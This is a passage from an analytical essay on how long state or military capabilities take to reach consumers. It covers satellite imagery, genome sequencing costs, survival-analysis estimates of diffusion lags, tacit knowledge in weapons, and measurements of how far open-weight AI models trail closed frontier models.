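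TheWrap illustrated its story with a satellite picture taken on 13 March, four days into the period that Planet was withholding. It shows smoke from a port on the Gulf of Oman after a drone strike, and it came from Sentinel, a European public programme that provides its pictures for free. Sentinel's sharpest pictures of this kind have pixels 10 metres across, enough to show a burning fuel depot but not a damaged truck. For people who relied solely on American companies, the request set the public view of the war back to roughly the standard of 1986. Washington has no licensing power over European or Chinese companies, so a government with a budget could buy images from them.

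Planet could also withhold only the pictures still on its own computers, and customers kept any they had already downloaded. When Anthropic switched off two AI models that June, users likewise kept the text and code they had already made but could no longer use those models to make more.

### What a sequencer reads

DNA is a long chain made from four kinds of chemical units, called bases and written A, C, G and T. One copy of the human genome has about 3 billion bases. A person carries two copies, one from each parent, or about 6 billion bases in all. Sequencing means finding the order of the bases.

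Machines can't yet read a human chromosome reliably from end to end in a single pass, so a laboratory breaks the DNA into short pieces, reads each piece and has a computer fit them together. Since 2001 the computer has usually done this by matching each piece against a reference genome. Two people's genomes are almost identical, so the useful result is a list of the places where the customer's genome differs from the reference.

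Any single reading contains errors, and some stretches go unread by chance, so laboratories read the genome many times. Coverage is the average number of times the machine reads each base. The common standard for today's short pieces is 30-fold coverage. For a human genome of 3 billion bases, that means reading 90 billion bases, or 600 million pieces of 150 bases each.

Genome sequences vary greatly in quality, so genomes at different prices may be different products. The Human Genome Project, the international public effort that produced the first reference sequence, finished in 2003 with fewer than one error in 100,000 bases. Most genomes since then are "draft" sequences, which cover around 90 percent of the genome with about one error in 1,000 bases.

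### What the price of a genome includes

The United States spent about $2.7 billion over 13 years on the Human Genome Project, according to the National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), the agency that led the American part of the project. Besides sequencing the human genome, this paid for mapping, new technology, research on ethics and the genomes of flies, worms and yeast. NHGRI estimates that the first human sequence itself cost between $500 million and $1 billion, including about $300 million for the draft and $150 million to finish it. The $3 billion often quoted as the cost of reading one genome was the projected American budget for the whole project.

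Sequencing a second human genome to the same quality would have cost about $50 million in 2003. Much of the saving over the first came from work that nobody had to repeat, such as mapping where each piece belonged. The project put its sequence online for anyone to use, so every later laboratory started with an expensive part of the job already done.

In 2001, NHGRI began collecting costs from the laboratories it funded and publishing the cost per genome. Its figure includes labour, chemicals, overheads, initial data processing and a share of the cost of the machines, spread over three years. It leaves out quality control, the development of new methods, the analysis that assembles raw readings into a genome and marks its differences from a reference genome, and any explanation of the results to a patient.

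For most of the early years, the published cost of a human genome was calculated and would not have matched any laboratory's actual bill. Wetterstrand and LoTempio explain in *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve* that laboratories reported what they spent per million bases, sequencing chickens and sea urchins as well as people. NHGRI then calculated what a human genome would have cost at that rate. Human DNA did not make up most of the laboratories' output until 2009.

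### How fast the cost fell

*Technological Change Driving Scientific Questions* (Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand) gives the full series, which ends in May 2022. These are some points from the series.

| Date | Cost per human genome |
|---|---|
| September 2001 | $95,263,072 |
| October 2007 | $7,147,571 |
| October 2008 | $342,502 |
| October 2011 | $7,743 |
| October 2015 | $1,245 |
| May 2022 | $525 |

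To turn two of these points into an annual rate, divide the later cost by the earlier one and take the root for the number of years between them. From September 2001 to May 2022 is about 20.7 years, so

(525 / 95,263,072)^(1/20.7) ≈ 0.56

The cost of sequencing a genome fell by an average of 44 percent a year, halving about every 14 months. If it had halved only every two years, the usual Moore's law rate for computing, a genome would still have cost about $78,000 in 2022.

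The average covers three periods with very different rates. The same calculation gives a fall of about 35 percent a year from 2001 to October 2007, about 82 percent a year over the next four years, and about 22 percent a year from then until 2022.

The change of method in 2008 explains the steep middle period. The older machines used Sanger sequencing, which reads each piece of DNA in its own thin tube. The newer ones fix millions of pieces to a glass surface and copy each into a small cluster. They then add chemically marked bases one step at a time, and a camera records the next letter of every cluster in a single picture. The pieces are much shorter, so coverage had to rise from 6-fold to 30-fold, but the machine reads so many at once that each letter costs very little.

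Extrapolating the cost of sequencing a genome would have failed both times the rate of decline changed. In October 2007, a forecast that the cost would keep falling 35 percent a year would have put it at about $1.3 million in October 2011, when it was actually $7,743. In 2011, a forecast that it would fall 82 percent a year for another four years would have put it at about $8 in October 2015, when it was actually $1,245. Each forecast would have been wrong by a factor of roughly 150. Forecasts of falling prices for AI models could be wrong for the same reason.

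The first of those errors was avoidable. The new kind of sequencer had been on the market since 2005, and NHGRI often collected figures on new machines before its laboratories used them for routine work. A forecaster who found out what the newest machines could do and who would soon buy them would have expected a break in the curve.

### Prices in 2025 and 2026

NHGRI's series stops in 2022, so newer figures come from companies promoting their own products. Illumina (2025), the largest maker of sequencers, put the price at about $200 a genome in August 2025, down from $1,000 in 2015 and around $20,000 in 2010. Ultima Genomics (2025), an American competitor, advertised an $80 genome in February 2025. By October 2026 it was advertising one for $60 (Ultima Genomics, 2026), a fall of about 16 percent a year.

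In February, Ultima charged $0.24 per million readings, so $80 bought about 333 million of them. Each reading is around 300 bases long, which gives about 100 billion bases in total, or a little more than 30-fold coverage. The $80 doesn't include the machine, staff, sample preparation or analysis.

A fuller package, Illumina's TruPath Genome, costs more, with a list price of $395 that includes all the chemicals and analysis at 30-fold coverage or better. It also covers parts of the genome that ordinary sequencing in short pieces can't resolve, such as genes with near-identical copies elsewhere. In most genes, it can tell which differences are on the same parent's copy.

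Consumers pay even more. Knome, an American company, sold the first whole-genome service for consumers at the end of 2007 for $350,000 including analysis, according to the reference site Akarinohon. Veritas Genetics brought the price down to $999 in 2016, and Nebula Genomics to $299 in 2020. In August 2026 Human Longevity (2026) began selling what it calls clinical-grade sequencing to anyone for $599. The consumer price no longer follows the cost of reading the DNA, probably because that cost is now a small part of it. Collecting the sample, running a certified laboratory and writing a report for a layperson don't get cheaper when reading the DNA does.

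The lag depends on the quality of genome required. Most genomes sold today are drafts, so the fair start date is June 2000, when the Human Genome Project completed its own draft. From then, it took about seven years before a rich person could buy their own genome sequence, and about 16 before someone with $1,000 could.

### A chip test and a whole genome

Most people who have had a DNA test had only selected positions in their genome read, not the whole sequence. In November 2007 the Californian company 23andMe began selling a test for $999 that read nearly 600,000 positions, about one in every 5,000. By the end of 2012 its test cost $99.

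These tests use a chip covered with short strands of DNA. Each strand matches one known position where people commonly differ, and the customer's DNA sticks to the strands it matches. The chip can only check for known differences that have been put on it. Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand trace such chips to a research project in the early 2000s that needed to compare more than 250 people. Sequencing them all might have cost more than $2.5 billion, so the researchers looked closely at selected stretches of DNA and then checked the known differences in larger groups. Chips that read nearly two million positions now cost about $50 a sample.

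Neighbouring differences tend to be inherited together, so a chip result also allows good guesses about positions the chip didn't check. Chip testing works well for ancestry and for common differences with small effects, but badly for rare mutations, which often matter more to the person who has one. The breast cancer test that 23andMe began offering in 2018 checked for only three of the thousands of variants that doctors know of in two genes, so a negative result meant little for most customers. Consumers could "read their DNA" by one standard in 2007 and by a much higher one in 2016, so a forecaster who confused the two would have been wrong by nine years.

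Regulators delayed consumers' access to some genetic health information. In November 2013 the US Food and Drug Administration ordered 23andMe to stop selling health reports that the agency hadn't approved, and the company brought back a smaller set from 2015. In the meantime, customers could still download their raw data and have other websites interpret it for a few dollars. The authorities could restrict the service but couldn't control the files people already had, as with Planet's pictures.

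Companies that sell these services also keep a copy of the data. When 23andMe filed for bankruptcy in March 2025, it held genetic data on about 15 million people, who could do little except ask the company to delete it. A nonprofit led by one of 23andMe's founders bought the business that July.

### Buying a result and owning the machine

Someone who wants to read DNA without telling anyone needs their own sequencer, and sequencers have reached consumers far more slowly than sequencing services have. Future Timeline (2026) reports that Element Biosciences, another American maker, priced its new benchtop model, VITARI, at $689,000, with deliveries due in the second half of 2026. The machine can read several genomes in one run and is small for its class. An earlier system built for the $100 genome weighed around 3.7 tonnes.

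Spreading the cost of such a machine over three years, as NHGRI does, comes to about $230,000 a year. A laboratory that reads 5,000 genomes a year pays about $46 per genome for the machine, while one that reads 100 pays about $2,300. Genomes are cheap only where somebody keeps an expensive machine busy, so consumers get the low price by giving up control of the machine.

The one real exception is the MinION, a handheld DNA sequencer that plugs into a laptop. The British company Oxford Nanopore has sold it since 2015, when a starter kit cost about $1,000. It pulls a strand of DNA through a tiny hole and identifies the bases from changes in an electric current. Researchers took it to West Africa during the Ebola epidemic to sequence samples of the virus. It is well suited to viruses, which may have only tens of thousands of bases, but sequencing a human genome with it is slow and expensive.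 People could therefore buy their own sequencer for small genomes about a year before the $999 human genome went on sale, but most still cannot afford to sequence large genomes on a machine of their own.

### Licences in one case, costs in the other

Licensing affected how long satellite pictures took to reach the public more than anything else did, at least after the mid-1980s. One piece of direct evidence is that GeoEye-1's owner had to blur its pictures for six years. The timing of rule changes is also evidence, since the United States loosened its limits soon after foreign companies exceeded them. Licensing explains less of the earlier delay. American spy satellites sent film back in capsules until the end of 1976, when one first transmitted its pictures digitally, and a company in 1970 would have had trouble selling photographs delivered by capsule. Engineering also took time, with five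 years between the Ikonos licence and a working satellite.

Sequencing a human genome required no licence. The Human Genome Project published its data as it went, the method was in scientific journals, and any laboratory with $95 million could have started in 2001. The public waited for the cost to come down. The regulators who stepped in focused on what companies told customers about their health and did not restrict the sequencing itself.

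Predicting the two lags requires different evidence. For satellite imagery, the most useful sign was a foreign company announcing a sharper satellite, because an American rule change tended to follow and took effect on a particular day. For gene sequencing, the most useful evidence was the cost per genome together with news of the next kind of machine.

Access to satellite imagery is also easier to take away than affordable gene sequencing. Planet's customers lost access to four weeks of pictures of the region, and to all new ones, through a single email. A single decision could not raise the price of a genome back to $7 million, because several competing companies in different countries know how to build the machines.

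## Technologies that never reached consumers, and what sets the speed

Satellite pictures reached consumers late mainly because of licensing, and genome sequencing mainly because it needed a cheaper method. Two cases can't show which kind of delay is more common, so it helps to compare all six in one table, using the same definitions in every row.

Each lag in the table is counted in years from the first working version. Affordable access means a price under $1,000, not adjusted for inflation. Most lags are rounded, and the night-vision ones could be off by several years.

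| Capability and threshold | First held | Legal | Affordable | Usable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPS position to within 100 metres | 1978 | 7 | 16 | 30 |
| Night vision that needs no lamp | 1965 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Live video from a small drone | 1991 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Public-key encryption | 1973 | 3 | 18 | 42 |
| Satellite pictures with 1-metre pixels | 1963 | 36 | 42 | 42 |
| A draft of one person's whole genome | 2000 | 7 | 16 | 16 |
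| Median | | 14 | 19 | 28 |

Encryption has the shortest lag in the legal column and ties for the longest in the usable column, so which of the six spread fastest depends on the end point. The affordable lag is the most useful of the three for comparing causes, because it ends when large numbers of people could have the capability.

### The missing cases

Estimating a typical lag from six capabilities that all reached the public introduces selection bias. It makes the lag look too short because the sample leaves out technologies that have not reached consumers.

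Four well-known military capabilities have never reached consumers. The United States exploded the first nuclear weapon in July 1945. The first operational stealth aircraft, the F-117, entered service in 1983. American spy satellites could probably take pictures with 10-centimetre pixels by the end of the 1970s. The American and Soviet armies both began using shoulder-fired heat-seeking anti-aircraft missiles around 1968. As of December 2026, the lags are at least 81, 43, 47 and 58 years respectively.

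Three more examples come from the cases already covered. Missile-armed drones like the Predator have been in combat for 25 years, and GPS satellites have been able to encrypt their military signal for 37 years. Generation III night-vision tubes are about 40 years old, and Americans can buy them, but not for under $1,000.

These seven cases are censored, so their lags are only minimums. Treating those minimums as final would wrongly assume that stealth aircraft, for example, reached consumers this month.

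### The Kaplan-Meier estimate

Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial ends and some of the patients are still alive. Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published the usual solution in 1958. It estimates S(t), the share of cases still waiting after t years:

S(t) = the product, over every lag up to t at which something reached the public, of (1 − d/n)

Here d is the number of capabilities that reached the public at that lag, and n is the number that had not yet done so just before it. Each bracket is the share of those n that did not reach the public at that lag. A censored case counts towards n only for as long as it was observed.

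With the six cases that diffused and the seven that did not, the calculation goes like this:

| Lag in years | Still waiting (n) | Reached the public (d) | 1 − d/n | S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 13 | 2 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 18 | 11 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| 20 | 10 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| 25 | 9 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.62 |
| 42 | 5 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.49 |

Between the last two rows, n falls from 9 to 5 because night vision reached the public at 25 years, and the observed waits for the armed drone, the encrypted signal and the Generation III tube end at 25, 37 and 40 years.

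On this estimate, half of the capabilities reach the public within about 42 years. The halfway point is 19 years if only the six successes are counted, and 25 years if only the four best-known failures are added, so the answer depends heavily on how many failures the forecaster happens to think of. Including attack submarines and anti-tank missiles would raise the estimate further, while including jet engines and the internet would lower it.

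Thirteen cases can show very little. A standard formula estimates the standard error as S(t) times the square root of the sum of d / (n × (n − d)) over the same rows. At 42 years this is about 0.15, so the share still waiting could plausibly be anywhere from 19 to 79 percent. The estimate at 42 years also depends on a single case, the satellite pictures. Without it, the curve never falls to one half.

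Even that range assumes a random sample, but somebody picked these thirteen by hand. A researcher could get a better sample by taking a list written before anyone knew the outcomes, such as a government's 1980 export control list, and following every entry to the present.

The method also assumes that a capability that hasn't yet reached the public has the same prospects as any other that has waited as long. This is implausible for nuclear weapons. Capabilities probably fall into two groups, one that reaches the public after roughly two decades and one that may never do so, and a single curve hides the difference. A forecaster would do better to first determine which group a new capability belongs to, which requires understanding what separates them.

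### Adoption lags over two centuries

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2008) measures a related delay, the adoption lag, which is the time between a technology's invention and its arrival in a given country. It covers 15 technologies, including railways, telephones, electricity and computers, in 166 countries.

Nobody recorded most of the arrival dates, so the researchers infer them from how usage grew. In a simplified form, the curve they fit is

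y = a + b·t + c·ln(t − τ − D)

where y is the logarithm of a country's use of the technology in year t, τ is the year of invention and D is the adoption lag. The last term rises steeply just after the technology arrives and then flattens out. A country whose curve is still bending sharply got the technology recently, and one whose curve is nearly straight got it long ago. The number a moves the whole curve up or down, and measures how heavily the country uses the technology once it has it.

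The average lag was 47 years, revised to 45 in the version published in 2010. The standard deviation was 39 years. Differences between technologies accounted for 54 percent of the variation in lags, and differences between countries for 18 percent.

*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) extended the method to 31 technologies in 139 countries, adding mobile networks, wind and solar power and electric cars. The average was 41 years, with a range from 117 years for mechanical spinning to 6 for the internet and 2 for 4G phone networks. Differences between technologies again explained much more of the variation than differences between countries.

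The technology itself matters about three times as much as where the buyer lives, so it makes sense for forecasters to spend most of their effort on the technology. Newer inventions also arrive faster: in the 2026 data, the lag is about 1.1 percent shorter for each later year of invention, so it halves roughly every 60 years. Comin and Hobijn found that this speeding up began long before computers.

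The recent part of the trend is less certain. 4G dates from 2009 and the data end in 2023, so no country in the sample could show a 4G lag longer than 14 years. The average leaves out countries that still had no 4G, which are censored cases, so the newest technologies appear to have spread faster than they did. Fink and colleagues also chose technologies that rich and poor countries had both widely adopted, so their sample, like the list of six, leaves out the failures.

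Some modern technologies were still slow to reach consumers, including solar power, with an average lag of 56 years, and electric cars, with 37. The electric-car figure counts from a 1973 General Motors prototype, but people were driving electric cars around 1900, and counting from then would roughly triple the lag.

Arrival in a country is also a weak end point, because a technology can be present for decades before most people there have it. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2013) found that over two centuries the lag before technologies arrived had become more similar in poor and rich countries, while the gap in how much people used them had widened. Fink and colleagues put use in developing economies at about 53 percent of the level in advanced ones.

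None of these studies measures how long a technology takes to pass from a state to its own citizens. The inventions they cover were mostly commercial from the start, and the first users in a country were often companies. The averages are therefore only a rough check on the lags in the first table.

### Do military inventions spread more slowly?

Many scholars expected military technology to spread poorly because defence firms work in a closed system, in which one customer sets the requirements, products last for decades, secrecy rules stop information from leaving, and paperwork keeps new companies out. Case studies supported this view, but nobody had tested it on a large sample until Jon Schmid, then at the Georgia Institute of Technology, did so in his 2017 paper *The Diffusion of Military Technology*.

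Schmid collected 17,735 inventions patented between 2006 and 2010 by 35 organisations, including Boeing, Raytheon, Thales and the US Navy. Specialists at a patent database had classed 2,112 of them as military. Patent applicants have to cite the earlier patents they build on, so Schmid measured an invention's spread by counting the later patents that cited it. The inventions averaged 2.3 citations, and 43 percent had none. He then compared military with civilian inventions, adjusting for the year, the breadth of the invention, the number of earlier patents it cited and the number of countries its patents covered.

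Military inventions got about 3 percent fewer citations. The margin of error runs from about 11 percent fewer to 6 percent more, which is consistent with a small difference but not a large one. Without the American patents, the gap grew to about 10 percent, still within the range that chance could produce.

The result is narrow because Schmid compared military and civilian inventions from the same 35 organisations. He had dropped companies like IBM and Samsung because less than 5 percent of their patents were military. If everything a defence contractor patents spreads slowly, whether military or civilian, this comparison would find no difference. He also counted citations from other weapons makers, and from the same company, as diffusion, so a missile patent cited only by missile designers would score well even if no civilian gained from it.

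Schmid thinks the barriers are real but offset, perhaps because armed forces fund an unusual number of general-purpose technologies, meaning ones that many industries can build on, such as semiconductors and the internet. He does not test this explanation. Averages like his also hide the difference, which he points out himself, between technologies like the internet and those like stealth, which led to few later inventions.

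### Cost

An affordable lag ends when the price falls to a chosen level, so in one sense cost explains every lag in that column. The rate of fall is more informative. If a price halves every h years, the time it needs to fall from P to a threshold T is

h × log₂(P / T)

The cheapest GPS receiver cost about $100,000 in 1984, and the price halved roughly every year. At that rate, it would reach $1,000 after 6.6 halvings, in about 1991. Generation III night vision cost perhaps $7,500 around 2010 and $3,500 in the mid-2020s, a little over one halving in 15 years. At that rate, it would fall to $1,000 around 2050, while at the GPS rate it would take less than two years.

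The formula is useful for forecasting a few years ahead but risky beyond that, as shown by the genome forecasts that were off by a factor of 150. It also doesn't explain why one price halves every year and another every 14 years. In these cases, the technologies whose prices fell quickly had millions of civilian customers or a new method, and genome sequencing had both.

### Copying, and skill that nobody can write down

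Some capabilities spread easily because all the necessary knowledge can be written down. Encryption is the clearest example. Nuclear weapons are the usual example of the opposite, although the physics has been in textbooks for decades.

*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), by the sociologist Donald MacKenzie and his Edinburgh colleague Graham Spinardi, explains why textbooks aren't enough to build a nuclear weapon. It separates explicit knowledge, which people can put into words, drawings or files, from tacit knowledge, such as how to ride a bicycle, which they can pass on only by showing someone or letting them practise. MacKenzie and Spinardi summarised the paper for a newspaper in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*

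The physicist Eugene Wigner advised his colleague Edward Teller not to join the laboratory at Los Alamos because he thought designing the atomic bomb would be too easy. The laboratory ended up with several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that physicists had underestimated.

In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. The Soviet project had excellent physicists and Stalin's full support, but it took four years to copy the bomb, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Britain, whose team included scientists who had worked on the original, took even longer to copy it.

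MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that if nuclear weapons designers retire and nobody trains replacements, their skill is lost, and a country that wanted the bomb back would have to repeat something like the original invention. By the mid-1990s the United States had only a few dozen fully experienced designers. Those they interviewed insisted that even million-line computer programs could not replace their judgement.

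The evidence better supports a weaker claim. The need for tacit knowledge seems to slow a copy down by some years, but it doesn't prevent one. The Soviet Union also had to produce plutonium in a country that the war had wrecked, so the four years don't measure the effect of missing skill alone, as the two sociologists admit. They also accept that people prepared to take short cuts could build a crude device fairly quickly, and say that South Africa partly did so.

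Night-vision tubes fit the same pattern on a smaller scale, since factories learn to make them by practice. The AK-47 rifle was much easier to copy. The Soviet Union adopted it in the late 1940s and kept it even from its North Korean allies during the Korean War. After 1956 Moscow let friendly countries make it, and Yugoslavia worked out how to build its own by taking one apart, according to reviews of a book by the security scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin in *Roundtable XII-14* (Law, Avant and colleagues, 2021). A determined state could copy the rifle in a few years, so the secrecy lasted only as long as Moscow wanted it to.

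### Scarce materials

A nuclear weapon needs enriched uranium or plutonium. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* lists these materials first among many requirements, including chemists, processing plants, money and institutions able to run a large construction project. Iraq had bought much of the equipment but had still not solved the problem of producing the materials when it lost the Gulf War in 1991.

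A scarce material also gives officials something to watch. A plant for making plutonium is large, and even South Africa's small secret programme was well known to American intelligence. But of the thirteen cases, only nuclear weapons depend on a material this hard to get. They also need rare skills, have no civilian buyers and are illegal to own, so it's unclear from these cases how much the scarcity of the material alone keeps them from consumers.

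### Which technologies reach violent groups

Cronin's *Power to the People* examines why some new technologies end up with terrorists and rebels and others don't. Her central distinction, which she also sets out in *Technology and Strategic Surprise* (2020), is between open and closed technological revolutions. In a closed revolution, governments and a few specialists control the important inventions, which are expensive and hard to build, such as nuclear weapons, battleships and radar. In an open one, anyone can buy the inventions, change them and find new uses for them. She classes the late nineteenth century and the present as open and most of the twentieth century as closed. In her view, the American government deliberately started the current open period around 1993, when it let companies develop information technology that public money had paid for.

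Cronin expects violent groups to adopt technologies that are accessible, cheap, simple to use, easy to carry, easy to hide and effective. Adoption is more likely if a technology is useful in many settings, works well with other new technologies, has symbolic power and can be used in ways its inventor never planned. Most of these traits also make for a good consumer product. These groups rarely use the most advanced technology of their time and tend to use common technology in unexpected ways.

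Dynamite is Cronin's main historical case. Alfred Nobel meant it for mining and construction, and armies found it too violent and unstable for artillery. He patented it and built factories around the world, but imitators brought out as many as 125 varieties. Governments hesitated to restrict it because railways and mines wanted it so badly. The vast majority of the 1,291 bombings Cronin counted took place within 150 miles of a high-explosives factory, according to Hammes (2020), in *Terror and Technology From Dynamite to Drones*.

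That figure suggests that supply mattered, but it's weaker evidence than it looks because explosives factories stood near mines, railways and industrial cities, where most anarchists and angry workers also lived.

Cronin also credits regulation with reducing bombings in Europe, while in the United States, which failed to regulate, bombings continued for decades. Hammes notes that they stopped only when the country dealt with their social causes. Law can evidently affect a product that is cheap and easy to copy, but this comparison doesn't show by how much.

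The political scientist Deborah Avant, one of the reviewers in the roundtable, asked why the book gives full chapters only to dynamite and the AK-47. Cronin answered that she never meant to study a random sample. She chose the two because of their enormous effect on political violence, and she also looked at explosives that did not catch on, such as guncotton and gelignite. Those comparisons are useful, but because they are all between explosives, they help explain why one explosive beat another more than why explosives spread and stealth aircraft did not. Avant also objected that the traits that make a technology attractive to terrorists make it useful to everybody else, so restricting technologies with those traits would stop a great deal of good.

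Military technologies can reach violent groups without reaching consumers. In 1986, about five years after the American army received its first Stinger missiles, Afghan fighters shot down three Soviet helicopters with four Stingers that the United States had given them through Pakistan. Shoulder-fired missiles have still not reached consumers after at least 58 years.

### Demand, rival makers and law

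The last three causes are hard to judge one at a time, so the table compares them across all thirteen cases. "Legal to buy" refers to private Americans today, and a "no" includes cases where the government just won't allow a sale. A plus sign marks a lag that has not ended. Some entries are judgement calls.

| Capability | Large civilian market | Makers in several countries | Legal to buy | Affordable lag |
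|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPS receiver | yes | yes | yes | 16 |
| Whole genome | yes | yes | yes | 16 |
| Public-key encryption | yes | yes | yes | 18 |
| Camera drone | yes | yes | yes | 20 |
| Lampless night vision | small | yes | yes | 25 |
| 1-metre satellite pictures | yes | yes | yes | 42 |
| Missile-armed drone | no | yes | no | 25+ |
| Encrypted GPS signal | no | yes, in rival systems | no | 37+ |
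| Generation III night vision | small | few | yes | 40+ |
| Stealth aircraft | no | yes | no | 43+ |
| 10-centimetre satellite pictures | some | few | yes | 47+ |
| Shoulder-fired missile | no | yes | no | 58+ |
| Nuclear weapon | no | yes | no | 81+ |

Having several makers does not distinguish the technologies that reached consumers from those that did not. Many countries produce shoulder-fired missiles and nine have nuclear weapons, but neither is sold to the public. Rival makers matter when they are willing to sell to the public, as France and Russia were with satellite pictures. Rivalry therefore seems to shorten legal delays but to do little where all the governments involved agree on a ban.

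Civilian demand fits the lags better than anything else in the table. Every capability with a large civilian market reached ordinary buyers, and none with no civilian market did. But the column for law is almost identical, so the main open question is whether demand or law explains the pattern. Governments ban a weapon more readily when few people have a peaceful use for it. Since 2004, Americans who possess a shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missile have faced at least 25 years in prison under federal law, and no industry lobbied to keep the missiles on sale. A ban on something that millions of people wanted would show which cause is stronger. The closest case is encryption, which reached consumers after about a decade of restrictions, but American law restricted only exports.

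The two night-vision rows give a cleaner comparison. Americans may own both kinds of tube, and the same sort of people want them, but the better one is still too expensive. The law can't explain that difference. The difficulty of making the tubes and the lack of a mass market could each explain it, but they occur together here, so it is hard to tell which matters more.

The satellite row is the exception. Sharp satellite pictures took 42 years to reach consumers, even though they had many potential buyers and several countries could supply them. Licensing and engineering both contributed to the lag, and when it began in the 1960s, there was no internet to distribute free pictures.

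The lags in the table also depend on how narrowly we define a capability. Consumers still can't buy cheap Generation III tubes, but a cheap thermal attachment lets a phone owner see people in the dark. Shoulder-fired missiles are still out of reach, but soldiers in Ukraine make guided weapons out of racing drones. A forecaster who tracks one device may therefore record a lag of 40 or 58 years and counting, even though the public can already do much of the same job another way.

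## Measuring how far open AI models trail the frontier

Measuring the lag for night vision means piecing together old product launches and price lists. AI models are easier to date, because developers announce them publicly and outside groups soon give most of them the same tests. Yet measurements from 2025 and 2026 put the best open-weight models three to ten months behind the best closed ones. The estimates vary partly because the lag really does differ between skills, and partly because each group calculates it differently.

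### Subtracting the dates

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for scoring models, and an index combines several benchmarks into one score. The usual method starts with an open-weight model's score, S. Then

lag = D − T

where D is the day the model's weights came out and T is the first day any closed model scored S or higher. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) applies this rule to GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. The first closed model to score as well was OpenAI's GPT-5.4, from 3.4 months earlier.

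The open-weight model's own score serves as the threshold, so nobody has to choose one, but the result leaves out how far closed models have advanced since reaching that score. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on that index when the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 60. Nobody could know at the time how many months open-weight models would take to reach 60.

All the models also have to be scored on the same tests. Artificial Analysis, the company behind that index, changes some of the benchmarks between versions, which makes old and new scores hard to compare. Raschka therefore used a different index from the same company, which puts models from different years on a common scale.

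### Lag at release and current lag

Moonshot, another Chinese developer, published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. The model scored 337 on Raschka's chosen index, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached on 1 September, so Kimi's lag at release was 64 days. On 3 December Kimi was still the best open-weight model, and the current lag had grown to 93 days only because 29 more days had passed.

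The current lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model, and then it drops. If a new open-weight leader is released L days behind the frontier and the next one follows G days later, the current lag averages L + G/2 days over that period. With a lag at release of 64 days and 60 days until the next leader, the average is 94 days. Two groups studying the same models can therefore report a lag of two months or three, depending on whether they average the lag over releases or over days.

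Defenders' preparation time is how long a particular closed model stays ahead of every model people can download, and neither number measures it exactly. Fable 5 came out ahead of every open-weight model on 9 June, and Kimi K3.1 Pro seems to have been the first to overtake it, 148 days later. Kimi K3.1 Pro also reached a higher level that closed models had first reached only 64 days earlier. The lag at release is the shortest of these waits, because closed models reached the lower scores earlier. A forecaster who treats it as the preparation time will usually underestimate how long defenders have.

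Claude Fable 5.2 led the closed models on 3 December with a score of 368. No open-weight model had matched that score, so its lag is censored, like the lag for stealth aircraft.

### Releases that did not lead

Amazon published the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December 2026. Ergo scored 323, a score a closed model had first reached 175 days earlier. It was the best American open-weight model, but anyone could already download the stronger Kimi K3.1 Pro, so Ergo's release did not change when the public got that level of ability.

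Including Ergo in an average would make the lag look longer than it is. Llama 3.1 405B, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K3, each probably the best open-weight model of its day, were 71, 130 and 95 days behind the frontier at release. With Kimi K3.1 Pro's 64 days, the average is 90. Adding Ergo raises it to 107, although nobody had to wait longer because of Ergo. If enough companies published weaker models, the average would rise even while the public got strong models sooner.

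Ergo's 175-day lag does matter to an organisation that is allowed to use only American models, because that rules out Kimi and leaves Ergo as the leading open model.

### Epoch AI's general index

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025 it found that, on that index, open-weight models had trailed the frontier by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with an uncertainty range of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The gap had sometimes closed altogether. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, was level with the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini that September.

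In May 2026 Epoch AI put the average lag at four months for the year so far. The gap in score had grown from about 7 points to 8. This apparent slow widening may not be real, because four months is well inside the earlier margin of error and Epoch AI had also changed its method. In 2025 it measured how much later open-weight models reached each score than closed models did. In 2026, for each day, it took the best open-weight model available and counted back to the last day when the best closed model was not clearly better.

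A closed model can reach a score long before any closed model beats it. Suppose a closed model scores 150 in January, a better one scores 160 in April, and an open-weight model scores 150 in July. Raschka's rule counts from January and puts the open-weight model six months behind. Epoch AI's newer rule gives three months, because it counts from April, when a closed model first scored above 150.

The measured lag also depends on what counts as "clearly better". Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from five months earlier, scored 153.5. The margin of error on Kimi's score ran from about 148 to 159, so the two could easily be equal. To account for this uncertainty, Epoch AI recomputes the index many times from random samples of the benchmark results and treats the open-weight model as having caught up if it comes out ahead at least 5 percent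 of the time. If Epoch AI required the open-weight model to have the higher score outright, the average lag would be six months instead of four.

### Tests of hacking skill

The lag in the one skill a defender cares about may be longer or shorter than the lag on a general index. AISI's July 2026 tests, which gave the range of four to seven months, used two kinds of hacking task. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or attacking a website. A data analyst with little security training could do 18 of them, and 8 would normally require someone with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task.

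At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, matched Opus 4.5, which had come out five months earlier.

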